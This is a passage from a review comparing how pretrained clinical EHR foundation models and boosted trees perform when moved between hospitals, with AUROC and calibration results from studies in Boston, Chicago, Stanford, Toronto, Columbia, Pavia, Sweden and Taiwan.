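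### From Boston to Chicago

The 2025 study by Burkhart and colleagues tests clinical outcomes. They trained an encoder with the architecture of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model to predict the next event in 289,677 hospital stays in Boston. They computed each patient's representation 24 hours after admission and fitted heads to predict four outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days, transfer to intensive care after the first day, and mechanical ventilation after the first day. For transfer and ventilation, they excluded patients who already had that outcome on the first day.

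They then ran the encoder and heads unchanged on 53,991 stays in Chicago. In a second version, they also fine-tuned the encoder for each outcome, still using only Boston labels. In a third, they continued fine-tuning on labelled Chicago stays, so only the first two count as moved unchanged. The table gives the AUROC for each version.

| Outcome | Heads only: Boston | Heads only: Chicago | Fine-tuned in Boston: Boston | Fine-tuned in Boston: Chicago | Fine-tuned again in Chicago: Chicago |
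|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay over seven days | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.789 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Later transfer to intensive care | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Later ventilation | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.867 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

With heads only, the score for predicting death fell by 0.024. The score for predicting transfer to intensive care fell by 0.266 to 0.529, which is barely better than guessing.

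The outcomes were about equally common in the two cities, so a difference in frequency can't be the cause. The cohort tables imply that about 4.6 per cent of eligible patients in Boston and 4.8 per cent in Chicago went to intensive care after the first day. For ventilation, the figures are 2.7 and 2.6 per cent.

Outcomes for Chicago's patients were not much harder to predict. The model trained partly on Chicago cases reached 0.766 for transfers, so at least 0.237 of the 0.266 loss came from the move. By the same calculation, the move caused at least 0.198 of the 0.243 lost on ventilation and at least 0.099 of the 0.132 lost on long stays.

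Burkhart and colleagues suggest that predictions of death transferred well because death is a distinct event that hospitals document carefully, so the patterns that precede it may be similar across hospitals. Whether a patient goes to intensive care or onto a ventilator also depends on hospital policy, free beds and, in 2020, pandemic triage rules, little of which is visible in the patient's record.

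Differences in how the two hospitals fill their records probably contributed as well. In the first 24 hours, a test patient's record averaged 97 tokens in Boston and 405 in Chicago. An outlier detector trained on the Boston representations flagged 9 per cent of the Boston test stays and 48 per cent of the Chicago ones. In Boston, the flagged stays averaged 467 tokens, and 87 per cent of those patients were in intensive care within a day. The other Boston stays averaged 62 tokens. In Chicago, even the unflagged stays averaged 352 tokens, and only 9 per cent of those patients were in intensive care.

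A long first-day record therefore usually meant intensive care in Boston but an ordinary patient in Chicago. Any part of the representation that tracks record length would mislead a head fitted in Boston and used in Chicago. The team did not test this directly, but it is consistent with their Chicago results. The heads performed about equally poorly there on flagged and unflagged stays (0.651 and 0.652 for long stays, 0.610 and 0.615 for ventilation), and both groups had long records.

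Fine-tuning in Boston raised the Boston scores by at most 0.014, but it raised the Chicago score for long stays by 0.099 and for transfers by 0.086. Accuracy at the source hospital was therefore a poor guide to accuracy at the target. Perhaps training on a single outcome led the encoder to discard some information about local routine that had helped it predict the next event. It may also have helped that fine-tuning used records cut off at 24 hours, like those in the test, whereas pretraining used complete stays.

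For the last column of the table, the team used the first 5 per cent of Chicago patients (6,997 stays) for training and another 5 per cent to choose the training settings. This raised the AUROC by 0.151 for transfers and 0.133 for ventilation, but lowered it by about 0.02 for both death and long stays. The decline for death may be because the 6,997 stays included only about 150 deaths. A shortage of labels is a less convincing explanation for the decline for long stays, since there were about 1,800 of them. These patients were first admitted between 1 March and 5 April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals, so their lengths of stay may have been a poor guide to the next two years. Local labels helped most for outcomes that depend on local decisions, and a hospital would need more labels to identify those outcomes.

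The Boston and Chicago data differ in several ways besides location. The Boston records end in 2019 and the Chicago records begin in March 2020, so the change of city coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. African American patients accounted for 65 per cent of the Chicago test stays and 17 per cent of the Boston ones, and the Chicago patients were about six years younger on average. Burkhart and colleagues also warn that the shared format may not have removed every difference in how the hospitals label devices or use certain tables.

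The study cannot show whether pretraining helped, because the team did not also move a task-specific model. Boosted trees trained on the same Boston stays might also have dropped to 0.53 for transfers, or they might have held at 0.65. The group's later exchange of models among three hospitals includes boosted trees and logistic regression.

A further analysis suggests that the representation was still useful in Chicago even where the heads had failed. For each stay, the team measured how far the representation moved during the first day, its largest single jump, and how unusual it was according to the outlier detector. When each hospital was analyzed separately, higher values of all three measures were associated with more deaths and longer stays at both, and in Chicago also with more transfers and ventilation. Even weak associations are statistically significant with tens of thousands of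 stays, but the results are consistent with the representation retaining information in Chicago that weights fitted in Boston could not use.

### A forecast in place of a head

Some pretrained models can predict an outcome without any head, and so without any labels, even at the source hospital. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, RAVEN, trained on the records of about 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. RAVEN predicts all the codes that will appear at a patient's next visit, given the date of that visit, whereas CLMBR-T-base predicts one event at a time. To forecast dementia within two years, the researchers enter a date two years ahead and combine the model's scores for the codes that define dementia.

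Chronic diseases make this kind of training too easy, because once a patient has a diabetes code, it recurs at most later visits and a model can do well by repeating it. The team therefore multiplied a code's weight in the loss by a factor λ for each time the code had already appeared in the patient's record. With λ = 0.5, a diabetes code that has already appeared three times counts one eighth as much as a new code, so first diagnoses have more influence on training.

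On held-out New York patients, RAVEN's average AUROC for seven diseases over two years was 0.780. A pretrained model that the team fine-tuned with labels separately for each disease averaged 0.767. Over five years, the two were about level (0.752 and 0.757). RAVEN ranked patients well, but its predicted risks had a larger squared error than giving every patient the average risk. Fitting a simple recalibration on labelled patients reduced the average expected calibration error at two years from 0.0132 to 0.00085. So even at its own hospital, RAVEN needs labels before its risks can be used as probabilities.

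Gao and colleagues then ran RAVEN, without further training, on the public Stanford records from *EHRSHOT* to predict which patients would receive each of six new diagnoses within a year of leaving hospital. RAVEN could use only 25 per cent of the Stanford rows, because the two health systems code many things differently and its vocabulary has no vital signs. The researchers compared it with boosted trees, logistic regression, a random forest and CLMBR-T-base, all of which had learned from Stanford labels. The CLMBR-T-base encoder was also trained at Stanford.

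With every available label, the best local model beat every version of RAVEN on all six diagnoses. The table shows four of them.

| New diagnosis within a year | Best version of RAVEN | Best local model, all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| Lupus | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.672 | 0.758 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.786 | 0.885 |

RAVEN could beat local models when those had few labels. For lupus and hypertension, it beat all four local models when they were trained on up to 128 labelled patients with the diagnosis and 128 without. For pancreatic cancer, it beat them with up to 32 of each. A hospital with no labels would therefore gain something from RAVEN. But moved task-specific models also beat local models that have few labels, as the boosted trees of Londschien and colleagues did, so beating local models trained on a few dozen cases is not evidence for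 pretraining in particular.

The table also slightly overstates RAVEN's performance, because it reports the best of three λ values for each disease, a choice that a hospital without labels could not have made. The New York results favoured λ = 0.5, but at Stanford the version without down-weighting (λ = 1) came first for four of the six diagnoses. For coeliac disease it scored 0.672, against 0.572 for λ = 0.5. The estimates are also imprecise, since only 20 test patients developed lupus and 21 developed coeliac disease. The 95 per cent confidence interval for lupus runs from 0.661 to 0.872.

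It is unknown how much performance RAVEN loses when moved from New York to Stanford, because the prediction tasks differed. In New York, the researchers excluded diseases that appeared within a year of the prediction, while at Stanford they predicted only those diseases. They also did not move a task-specific model from New York to Stanford.

### Boston models tested at Stanford

Shin and Kim (2026) measured the same outcomes at the source and target hospitals in *GLoC-EHR*. They trained an encoder on Boston records to fill in hidden codes. The encoder feeds a small language model, which answers yes-or-no questions such as whether the patient will stay longer than seven days. The question replaces a prediction head, but the model still needs labelled cases from Boston for training. It needs no labels from the target hospital.

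The researchers ran the model on Stanford patients after deleting every event whose code was missing from the Boston vocabulary. For comparison, they also moved EHR-BERT to Stanford. It uses the same kind of encoder, with an ordinary head for each outcome.

| Outcome | GLoC-EHR, Boston | GLoC-EHR, Stanford | EHR-BERT, Boston | EHR-BERT, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.955 | 0.929 | 0.958 | 0.931 |
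| Stay over seven days | 0.867 | 0.758 | 0.867 | 0.753 |
| Readmission within thirty days | 0.798 | 0.640 | 0.787 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.873 | 0.776 | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Both models' scores fell by about 0.1 on average, and the remaining difference between them at Stanford is no larger than the variation between training runs. Attaching a language model did not affect how much the encoder's performance dropped. Another version of EHR-BERT, which represented codes by their identifiers rather than their written descriptions, predicted death and long stays equally well but fell to 0.557 on readmission.

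Some of the performance loss on readmission may come from how Stanford records hospital stays. Its data often split one stay into several consecutive visits, and 61 per cent of successive inpatient visits began within a day of the previous discharge. Shin and Kim merged such visits, which reduced 40,627 visits to 12,699 admissions. Merging lowered the share of admissions followed by a readmission from 39 to 23.7 per cent, but the share in Boston was only 6.9 per cent. The gap suggests that the label does not identify the same kind of patient at both hospitals.

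The predicted risks transferred less well than the rankings of patients. GLoC-EHR predicted an average long-stay risk of 57 per cent for Stanford patients, but only 31 per cent had a long stay. The rate in Boston was 37 per cent, so the model was not simply reproducing Boston's rate. Bed planning based on these predictions would allow for nearly twice as many long stays as occurred.

In *EHR-R1*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 72 billion parameters on Boston records written out as text, with about 300,000 worked examples of clinical reasoning. They then used the largest one to predict 14 outcomes at Stanford without further training. Its AUROC was about 10 per cent higher than those of the other language models they tested, including general models such as Qwen2.5-72B and a medical one, MedGemma-27B.

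Those rivals are weak baselines. In the Boston tests by Shin and Kim, Llama-3.3-70B, a general language model reading the records as text, averaged 0.664, while boosted trees on code counts averaged 0.864. The comparison by Liao and colleagues shows that training on one hospital's records helps a language model read another's. It doesn't show how the trained model would compare with one built for the purpose, whether moved or local.

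### Held-out hospitals in one Swedish region

Losses in accuracy can be much smaller between hospitals that work alike. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (Dippel, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied 42,820 patients at six hospitals in Västra Götaland, Sweden. At each patient's first hospital diagnosis of heart failure, a pretrained transformer with 34 million parameters estimated the risk of death and of an unplanned return to hospital within a year. In one experiment, the researchers trained on four hospitals and tested on the other two, one small and one medium-sized. Accuracy at the two new hospitals was similar to accuracy at the four used for training.

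The six hospitals share a regional health authority, national code systems and standard units, so this test avoids most of the obstacles to moving the Boston models. For the two new hospitals, the team discusses comparisons only with other pretrained sequence models, so this result also does not show whether pretraining outperforms boosted trees.

On the whole cohort, the pretrained model had higher average precision than boosted trees on code counts (0.574 against 0.525 for death). When the team trained and tested the models at one hospital at a time, boosted trees tended to do better at hospitals with few patients and had the best average for death. A small hospital with labelled cases might therefore do better training its own boosted trees than its own transformer. The team did not describe a comparison that would show whether a transformer from larger neighbouring hospitals would do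 better still.

### Why these results cannot rank the two kinds of model

The table lists what each team compared its moved model with at the new hospital.

| Moved model | Compared at the new hospital with | Did the comparison model also move? |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago study, from Boston | later versions of the same model | yes, with extra fine-tuning |
| RAVEN, from New York to Stanford | boosted trees, logistic regression, random forest, CLMBR-T-base | no, all learned from Stanford labels |
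| GLoC-EHR, from Boston to Stanford | EHR-BERT, also pretrained | yes |
| EHR-R1, from Boston to Stanford | general and medical language models | no, used as released |
| Swedish heart-failure model | other pretrained sequence models | yes |

None of the five studies moved a task-specific model from the same source. The comparison with RAVEN comes closest to a practical choice because it compares a moved model with local ones, but only the local models used local labels. RAVEN scored lower when the local models used all the labels, and that gap combines the effects of missing labels and missing codes.

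Londschien and colleagues indirectly compared the intensive-care model of Burger and colleagues with boosted trees moved to new hospitals. The comparison suggests that the two may perform about equally well, at least on intensive-care data that researchers have harmonised by hand.

The absolute scores are more informative, and they show the same pattern in two moves out of Boston. Scores for predicting death fell by 0.024 in the move to Chicago and by 0.026 in the move to Stanford, but stayed at 0.88 or above. Scores for predicting long stays fell by 0.132 and 0.109. A hospital that receives a pretrained model with its heads can reasonably expect it to rank patients by their risk of dying. It should not expect the same for outcomes that depend on beds, discharge policy or local definitions, and it should not assume that the predicted risks are accurate.

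Pretraining explains little of the good results on death, because task-specific models such as Epic's intensive-care mortality model also predict death well after a move. A pretrained model would have to show its advantage on harder outcomes, and Shin and Kim could easily have made that comparison by also testing their Boston-trained boosted trees at Stanford. In Boston, the trees averaged 0.864, against 0.873 for GLoC-EHR. If the trees had lost less than 0.088 in the move, they would have outperformed GLoC-EHR at Stanford.

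## A frozen encoder with a head fitted at the new hospital

A hospital with labelled cases can freeze an encoder trained elsewhere and fit its own head to those cases. This is worthwhile only if the resulting model beats boosted trees trained on the same cases. Researchers have made this comparison in Toronto, Boston, New York and Pavia, with conflicting results.

### The Stanford encoder in Toronto and Boston

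In 2024, Guo and colleagues tested CLMBR-T-base at SickKids and on the Boston data. They predicted eight outcomes for inpatients: death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within thirty days, and five abnormal laboratory results (low blood sugar, low sodium, high potassium, low platelets and anaemia). Readmission predictions used the record up to midnight on the day of discharge, and all others used the record up to midnight on the day of admission. For each outcome, the team fitted a head on the frozen encoder and trained boosted trees on the same patients' code counts. They tuned the trees extensively and did not update the encoder, so the set-up did not favour it.

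| Model | Toronto: mean AUROC | Toronto: ECE | Boston: mean AUROC | Boston: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.015 | 0.807 | 0.016 |
| Stanford encoder, frozen, with local heads | 0.880 | 0.005 | 0.828 | 0.007 |
| Stanford encoder after continued pretraining, with local heads | 0.901 | 0.006 | 0.848 | 0.005 |

The frozen encoder outperformed the trees by 0.024 in Toronto (95 per cent confidence interval −0.009 to 0.072) and by 0.020 in Boston (−0.010 to 0.062). Neither difference is statistically significant. The intervals are wide partly because Guo and colleagues resampled the outcomes as well as the patients, since a different set of eight outcomes might have given a different average.

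Calibration was significantly better with the encoder in both cities. But the encoder was paired with logistic regression and compared with trees, and logistic regression often gives well-calibrated risks whatever its inputs, so pretraining may not be the reason.

### The fewer the cases, the larger the lead

The table shows a pattern that can't be seen in the averages. It lists the outcomes in order of how many Toronto patients had each one. The lead is the AUROC of the frozen Stanford encoder with local heads minus the AUROC of the local trees.

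| Outcome | Toronto: cases | Toronto: encoder's lead | Boston: cases | Boston: encoder's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more | 6,115 | −0.051 | 12,215 | −0.039 |
| Readmission within thirty days | 2,275 | −0.009 | 259 | +0.076 |
| Anaemia | 1,073 | −0.001 | 2,954 | −0.024 |
| Low platelets | 726 | +0.009 | 1,342 | +0.013 |
| Low blood sugar | 459 | +0.035 | 719 | +0.022 |
| High potassium | 352 | +0.044 | 375 | +0.100 |
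| Death in hospital | 216 | +0.048 | 1,599 | +0.006 |
| Low sodium | 92 | +0.142 | 385 | +0.019 |

In Toronto, the encoder's lead grows with each row down the table. Across both cities, the encoder led in all nine results for outcomes with fewer than 1,000 cases. It led in two of the other seven, by at most 0.013.

Readmission and death were each rare in one city and fairly common in the other, which helps to separate the effect of the number of cases from that of the kind of outcome. For readmission, the trees did slightly better in Toronto, with 2,275 cases, while the encoder was ahead by 0.076 in Boston, with 259. For death, the encoder had a clear lead in Toronto, with 216 cases, and almost no lead in Boston, with 1,599.

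A plausible explanation is that the trees have to learn which codes matter from the labelled cases alone, whereas the representation already combines related codes. With thousands of cases, the trees can learn this and also use local details that the Stanford encoder drops, since it processed only about half as many events in Toronto as a local encoder did. But missing codes can't fully explain the result for long stays, because encoders that Guo and colleagues pretrained from scratch in each city also did worse than the trees on that outcome, by 0.019 in Toronto and 0.005 in Boston.

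The results for rare outcomes are also the noisiest. Only about 14 of the Toronto test patients had low sodium, and the confidence interval for the trees' AUROC on that outcome runs from 0.579 to 0.957. Without this outcome, the simple average of the encoder's leads in Toronto falls from 0.027 to 0.011.

The team also tested the effect of scarce labels. For each outcome they drew between 2 and 1,024 training patients, half of them cases where enough existed, and repeated the draw 20 times. The frozen encoder's AUROC was on average 13 per cent higher than that of trees trained on the same patients. With continued pretraining, the encoder's AUROC was 19 per cent higher, and 128 labelled patients were enough to match the average AUROC of trees trained on all the labels, which came from roughly 27,000 patients in Toronto and 31,000 in Boston.

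Training the head on equal numbers of cases and non-cases distorts its predicted risks, because half the patients in the training data have the outcome. Guo and colleagues corrected for this before measuring calibration by adjusting the predictions to each outcome's true frequency, as one would for a model moved between hospitals with different death rates. For death in Toronto, the correction changes a predicted risk of 50 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and one of 90 per cent to about 5 per cent.

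The 13 per cent gain probably overstates what a hospital with few labels would get. Guo and colleagues limited the number of training patients but chose each model's settings on the full validation set, which in Toronto added about 5,700 labelled patients. Boosted trees trained on a few dozen patients are also a weak baseline, because they have little data to split. The encoder would still have to beat trees trained at another hospital and partly refitted at the new one, as in the study by Londschien and colleagues.

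### Continued pretraining, and encoders from smaller hospitals

Continued pretraining turned the encoder's uncertain lead into a significant one, of 0.044 in Toronto and 0.039 in Boston. It needs no extra labels, but it needs many local records. The Stanford encoder needed 10 per cent of the Toronto pretraining patients (about 160,000) or 40 per cent of the Boston ones (about 116,000) to match an encoder pretrained from scratch on all the local data. Continued pretraining also took 58 to 70 per cent less time than pretraining from scratch.

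Guo and colleagues also varied how many patients' records the local encoders were trained on. An encoder pretrained only on Toronto records did significantly worse than the frozen Stanford one when it had at most 1 per cent of the patients, about 16,000. It did significantly better only once it had 80 per cent, more than a million.

A moved encoder does not always beat local trees. The team ran the Boston encoder on Toronto patients and the Toronto encoder on Boston patients, with heads fitted at the target hospital. Averaged over the eight outcomes, the Boston encoder scored about 0.851 in Toronto, level with the local trees (0.853), and the Toronto encoder scored about 0.782 in Boston, below the trees (0.805). The Stanford encoder averaged 0.880 in Toronto and 0.826 in Boston, significantly better than the exchanged encoder in each city. Its advantage remained significant when all three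 encoders had continued pretraining.

Guo and colleagues had expected this result because Stanford's pretraining data are larger and more varied. The Toronto encoder learned from about 100 million coded events and the Boston one from about 180 million, while Stanford's records contain an estimated 1.8 billion. The encoders also learned from patients of different ages. Toronto's data came only from a children's hospital, Boston's came from intensive care and emergency patients at an adult hospital, and Stanford's include both adults and children. The experiment therefore shows that the source of the encoder matters a great deal, but not whether the number of records or their variety matters more.

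Even the exchanged encoders fit the pattern for rare outcomes. The Boston encoder predicted low sodium in Toronto with an AUROC of 0.936, against 0.783 for the local trees, although the trees did better on six of the eight outcomes.

### A Stanford model at Columbia

The result from New York is much less favourable. In *FoMoH*, the first version of the Columbia benchmark, Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) pretrained six models from scratch on the records of about 5.3 million patients. They also ran a Mamba model with public weights, pretrained at Stanford, on the Columbia records without changing it. Mamba reads a sequence step by step and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer compares each event with earlier ones directly. For every model, they fitted logistic regression heads on up to 100,000 Columbia patients per outcome.

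The benchmark has fourteen outcomes: death in hospital, readmission, a long stay and eleven new diagnoses within a year. The team predicted the diagnoses only for patients already at risk. For example, patients in the pancreatic cancer task had to have suggestive symptoms, a related diagnosis or another digestive cancer. This restriction makes the predictions more useful to a doctor and harder to get right, because the model can't score well just by telling sick patients from healthy ones.

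For each outcome, the task-specific baseline was the best of four models: logistic regression and boosted trees, each trained once on simple code counts and once on richer features that also include minimum and maximum values over several time windows. The moved Mamba model scored below this baseline on thirteen of the fourteen outcomes and below the Mamba model pretrained at Columbia on all fourteen. The table gives the AUROC for nine of the diseases.

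| New diagnosis within a year | Best task-specific model | Mamba pretrained at Columbia | Mamba moved from Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.894 | 0.863 | 0.811 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.792 | 0.751 | 0.712 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.779 | 0.751 | 0.669 |
| Hypertension | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.689 |
| Osteoporosis | 0.720 | 0.708 | 0.645 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.714 |
| Lupus | 0.697 | 0.776 | 0.649 |
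| Fatty liver disease | 0.684 | 0.709 | 0.673 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.570 | 0.635 | 0.628 |

The moved model beat the task-specific baseline only on coeliac disease. For chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, the moved model scored 0.524, hardly better than guessing, while the local Mamba model scored 0.687. Some of these differences are within the noise, since the standard deviation of the moved model's score for lupus is 0.035, but noise is unlikely to explain why it scored below the local Mamba model in all fourteen comparisons.

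Pang and colleagues also ranked eight competitors by AUROC on each outcome and averaged the ranks. With all the labels, the moved model came last, averaging 7.64 to the task-specific baseline's 3.43. With heads fitted to only 100 patients, the gap was smaller, but the baseline still ranked better, averaging 4.64 to the moved model's 6.07.

The moved model did better than the baseline on one measure, as its AUROC varied less with how often patients used the health system. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the AUROC of a model that ranks everyone poorly has little room to fall in any group.

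This is a test of one model at one target, since the missing information about units ruled out MOTOR.

### Length of stay in Pavia

The results from Pavia fall between these. Nicora and colleagues froze CLMBR-T-base, computed representations for 81,371 admissions, and trained new models on 80 per cent of them to predict length of stay. They used boosted trees and a small neural network instead of a logistic regression because the outcome is a number of days. They also trained both kinds of model on code counts.

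The neural network trained on the representations reached an R² of 0.705, and the best count model, boosted trees, reached 0.685. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for, so a perfect model scores 1 and one that predicts the average for everybody scores 0. The typical error was 3.0 days for the network and 3.2 days for the trees.

Much of both scores comes from distinguishing types of ward, because stays are far longer in rehabilitation than in surgery. A model with only the patient's age, sex, department and number of admissions in the past six months reached an R² of 0.5. Every model did worse within a single type of ward than on the whole hospital. The representations did better than the counts in surgery, with an R² of 0.569, but worse in rehabilitation (0.33 against 0.36) and oncology (0.16 against 0.17). In oncology, ten codes make up 99.2 per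 cent of one table in the hospital's database and the cancer stage is missing, so both kinds of model had little information to use.

The overall lead of representations over counts depends on patients without a history. On the 3,558 test admissions from patients admitted only once, the best model on representations scored 0.797 and the best on counts 0.726. On the 4,543 from patients admitted several times, boosted trees on counts led, with 0.679 against 0.618 for representations. This is surprising because a sequence model is supposed to be especially good at using a long history.

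The count models also did not use all the Italian codes. Nicora and colleagues state that codes from a patient's earlier admissions were counted only if they had been mapped to the Stanford vocabulary. They do not say whether the same rule applied to codes from the first day of the current stay. If it did, the count models also lost most drug codes and many laboratory codes. A hospital building its own count model would have no reason to discard those codes. Since the representations led by only 0.02, using the full set of Italian codes might have reversed the result.

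The encoder held up somewhat better over time. When the team trained on admissions before 2019 and tested on those after 2020, R² was 0.65 for the representations and 0.608 for the best count model. The same doubt about the codes applies here. The Pavia study suggests that a Stanford encoder can do about as well as counts in a country with a different health system, for an outcome with tens of thousands of labels. That is roughly the most one should expect with so many labels, judging by the Toronto and Boston evidence.

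### Encoders pretrained in Taiwan

Two studies moved encoders between Taiwan and the United States. Both measure how much of the benefit of local pretraining an encoder pretrained in the other country can provide, although neither is a clean test of a frozen encoder.

In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) built EHR-FM, a family of models trained to predict the next event. Their data cover more than 3 million patients from Taiwan's national health insurance database and about 2 million from several American states. They translated all codes into one shared set, first using official conversion tables, then matches proposed by a language model, and finally similarity between the written descriptions.

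In one experiment, they pretrained a 160-million-parameter version on different data, each time with the same total number of tokens. They then fine-tuned the whole network on labelled American patients to predict eleven chronic diseases.

| Pretraining data | Average AUROC on American patients |
|---|---|
| None | 0.884 |
| 6 billion Taiwanese tokens | 0.898 |
| 100 million American tokens, repeated 60 times | 0.910 |
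| 3 billion Taiwanese tokens, plus the American ones repeated 30 times | 0.912 |

Taiwanese records gave a little over half the gain that American records did, although the Taiwanese data had 60 times as many distinct tokens. Local data therefore help far more per record, even after careful translation of the codes. Adding the Taiwanese data to the American data helped slightly.

Boosted trees averaged at most 0.858 on the same American diseases. The network beat them by 0.026 without pretraining and by 0.040 after pretraining only in Taiwan. Most of its advantage therefore came from the type of model and its access to the order and timing of events, and pretraining abroad added 0.014. A frozen encoder could gain less from pretraining, because fine-tuning uses the labelled patients to correct what the encoder learned abroad.

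Sun and colleagues also tested EHR-FM on the public Stanford records, with between 1 and 128 cases of each new diagnosis. With almost every number of cases, the 160-million-parameter version had a higher AUROC than CLMBR-T-base, even though EHR-FM was trained elsewhere and CLMBR-T-base was trained on Stanford's own patients. However, Sun and colleagues usually adjust the whole network to the labelled cases, so this result doesn't show that a frozen EHR-FM would have a higher AUROC too.

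The other study, in Zhang's *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026), trains a separate encoder for each outcome, using Taiwanese patients whose outcomes are known. Training pulls together the representations of patients who later had the outcome, such as a heart attack, and separates them from those of other patients. It doesn't pull the other patients' representations together, since those patients may have little in common. Such an encoder can't serve many outcomes, so it is closer to a task-specific model that the new hospital adjusts than to a general patient representation.

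On the Boston data, Zhang compared a Taiwanese encoder with two identical networks, one started from random weights and one pretrained on Boston patients. For death within 90 days, the AUROCs were 0.888 starting from random weights, 0.914 with the Taiwanese encoder and 0.924 with Boston pretraining. For long stays, they were 0.785, 0.833 and 0.855. The Taiwanese encoders gave about 70 per cent of the gain from pretraining in Boston. That share is higher than in the EHR-FM experiment, but these encoders had also been trained on Taiwanese labels for the outcome they were to predict.

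The Stanford results again depend on the number of labels. The table compares the average precision of the Taiwanese encoders, adapted to Stanford labels, with that of the best of four models on the same labels: CLMBR-T-base with a head, boosted trees, logistic regression and a random forest.

| Outcome | 16 cases: best Stanford model | 16 cases: Taiwanese encoder | All labels: best Stanford model | All labels: Taiwanese encoder |
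|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.118 | 0.153 | 0.184 | 0.191 |
| Hypertension | 0.224 | 0.266 | 0.258 | 0.295 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.123 | 0.151 | 0.472 | 0.305 |
| Lupus | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.179 | 0.093 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.517 |
| Readmission within thirty days | 0.297 | 0.243 | 0.412 | 0.343 |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.181 | 0.090 | 0.324 | 0.138 |

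With 16 cases, the Taiwanese encoders did better on all five diseases Zhang tested. With all the labels, they still did better on heart attack, hypertension and high cholesterol, but much worse on pancreatic cancer and lupus. They did worse on intensive care admission at every number of labels, as one would expect for an outcome that depends on a hospital's beds and rules.

The comparison at 16 cases is uneven because the Taiwanese encoders learned from the labels of millions of patients, while the Stanford models had only the 16 cases. To check how much those labels mattered, Zhang trained the same network directly on them, using a tenth of the Taiwanese patients. For heart attack at Stanford, this raised average precision only from 0.112 with random weights to 0.116, while the special training method reached 0.144. The two Taiwanese studies are not independent, since both come from Carnegie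 Mellon University and use the same insurance database.

### Why Toronto and Columbia disagree

The frozen Stanford encoder was slightly ahead of the local task-specific models in Toronto and Boston, but the frozen Stanford model was clearly behind at Columbia. Both teams also pretrained an encoder of the same design on the target hospital's own records, so each result can be split into the local encoder's gain over the task-specific model and the loss from using Stanford's encoder instead of the local one. The figures are simple averages over the eight outcomes of Guo and colleagues and the nine diseases in the Columbia table.

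| Target | Gain of a local encoder over the task-specific model | Loss from using Stanford's encoder instead | Result: moved encoder minus task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | +0.046 | 0.019 | +0.027 |
| Boston | +0.043 | 0.021 | +0.022 |
| Columbia | +0.011 | 0.055 | −0.043 |

Pretraining helped less at Columbia to begin with, and the loss from the move was more than twice as large. Any explanation has to account for each difference separately.

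The number of labels explains part of the conflict. Columbia's heads and trees could train on up to 100,000 patients per outcome, about three times as many as in Toronto or Boston, and trees gain most from extra cases. For long stays, which are common everywhere, the trees did better at all three hospitals. But some Columbia diseases also had few labelled cases. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome, roughly equals an outcome's frequency when the outcome is rare. For lupus and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia it was about 0.001, which implies no more than about 150 cases among 100,000 patients. Based on the Toronto pattern, the encoder should have had a clear lead on such diseases, but the moved Mamba model did worse on both.

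The 100-patient test at Columbia was also harder than its sample size suggests. Pang and colleagues kept each outcome at its natural frequency, so 100 patients would include about ten cases of a disease that one in ten develops. A balanced sample of 128 patients in the Toronto study had 64 cases.

Five of the eight outcomes in Toronto and Boston are laboratory results during the current stay, whereas eleven of the fourteen at Columbia are diagnoses up to a year ahead. This could explain the difference, but predicting diagnoses is not enough on its own to make a moved encoder fail. Other Stanford and Taiwanese encoders transferred reasonably well on diagnoses. MOTOR kept an average lead of 0.037 over local task-specific models when Steinberg and colleagues moved it to Boston, and Zhang's encoders did better on diseases than on hospital operations.

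The strength of the baseline matters more. Guo and colleagues compared the encoder with one set of boosted trees on counts, while the Columbia team took the best of four models for each outcome. The later version of the Columbia benchmark lists all four separately. On the nine diseases, the best of the four averaged 0.727 and boosted trees on simple counts averaged 0.705. If the Columbia team had used only those trees, the moved model's deficit would have been about 0.02 instead of about 0.04. Choosing the best model separately for each disease also inflates the baseline's score somewhat, especially for rare diseases, where scores vary a lot by chance.

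The Mamba model's design, which ignores patients' ages and the time between events, probably accounts for most of the remaining shortfall in the gain from pretraining. When the Columbia team pretrained MOTOR on the same local records, it averaged 0.770 on the nine diseases, compared with 0.742 for the local Mamba model. MOTOR's average was 0.039 above that of the best task-specific models, close to the gains in Toronto and Boston. A hospital that judged pretraining by Mamba alone would therefore underestimate it. But even with its better design, MOTOR would have averaged only about 0.715 if it had lost as much in the move as Mamba did, which is below the 0.731 of the best task-specific models.

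The leading suspected cause of the larger loss from the move is the mapping of codes. Pang and colleagues report a "severe lack of overlap" between the Stanford model's vocabulary and Columbia's codes. Their converted records keep Columbia's original codes, whereas the public Stanford records mostly use SNOMED. Unless the codes were translated, many Columbia diagnoses would have reached the moved model as unknown codes or not at all, and diagnoses are presumably the most useful inputs for predicting other diagnoses.

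The Toronto, Boston and Pavia teams, by contrast, mapped their records to the kind of codes the Stanford encoder expects. In Toronto, the encoder still missed about half the events that a local encoder could process, yet its average AUROC was only 0.019 lower. The Columbia loss would therefore have to come from the encoder missing more events, or more important ones, than it did in Toronto.

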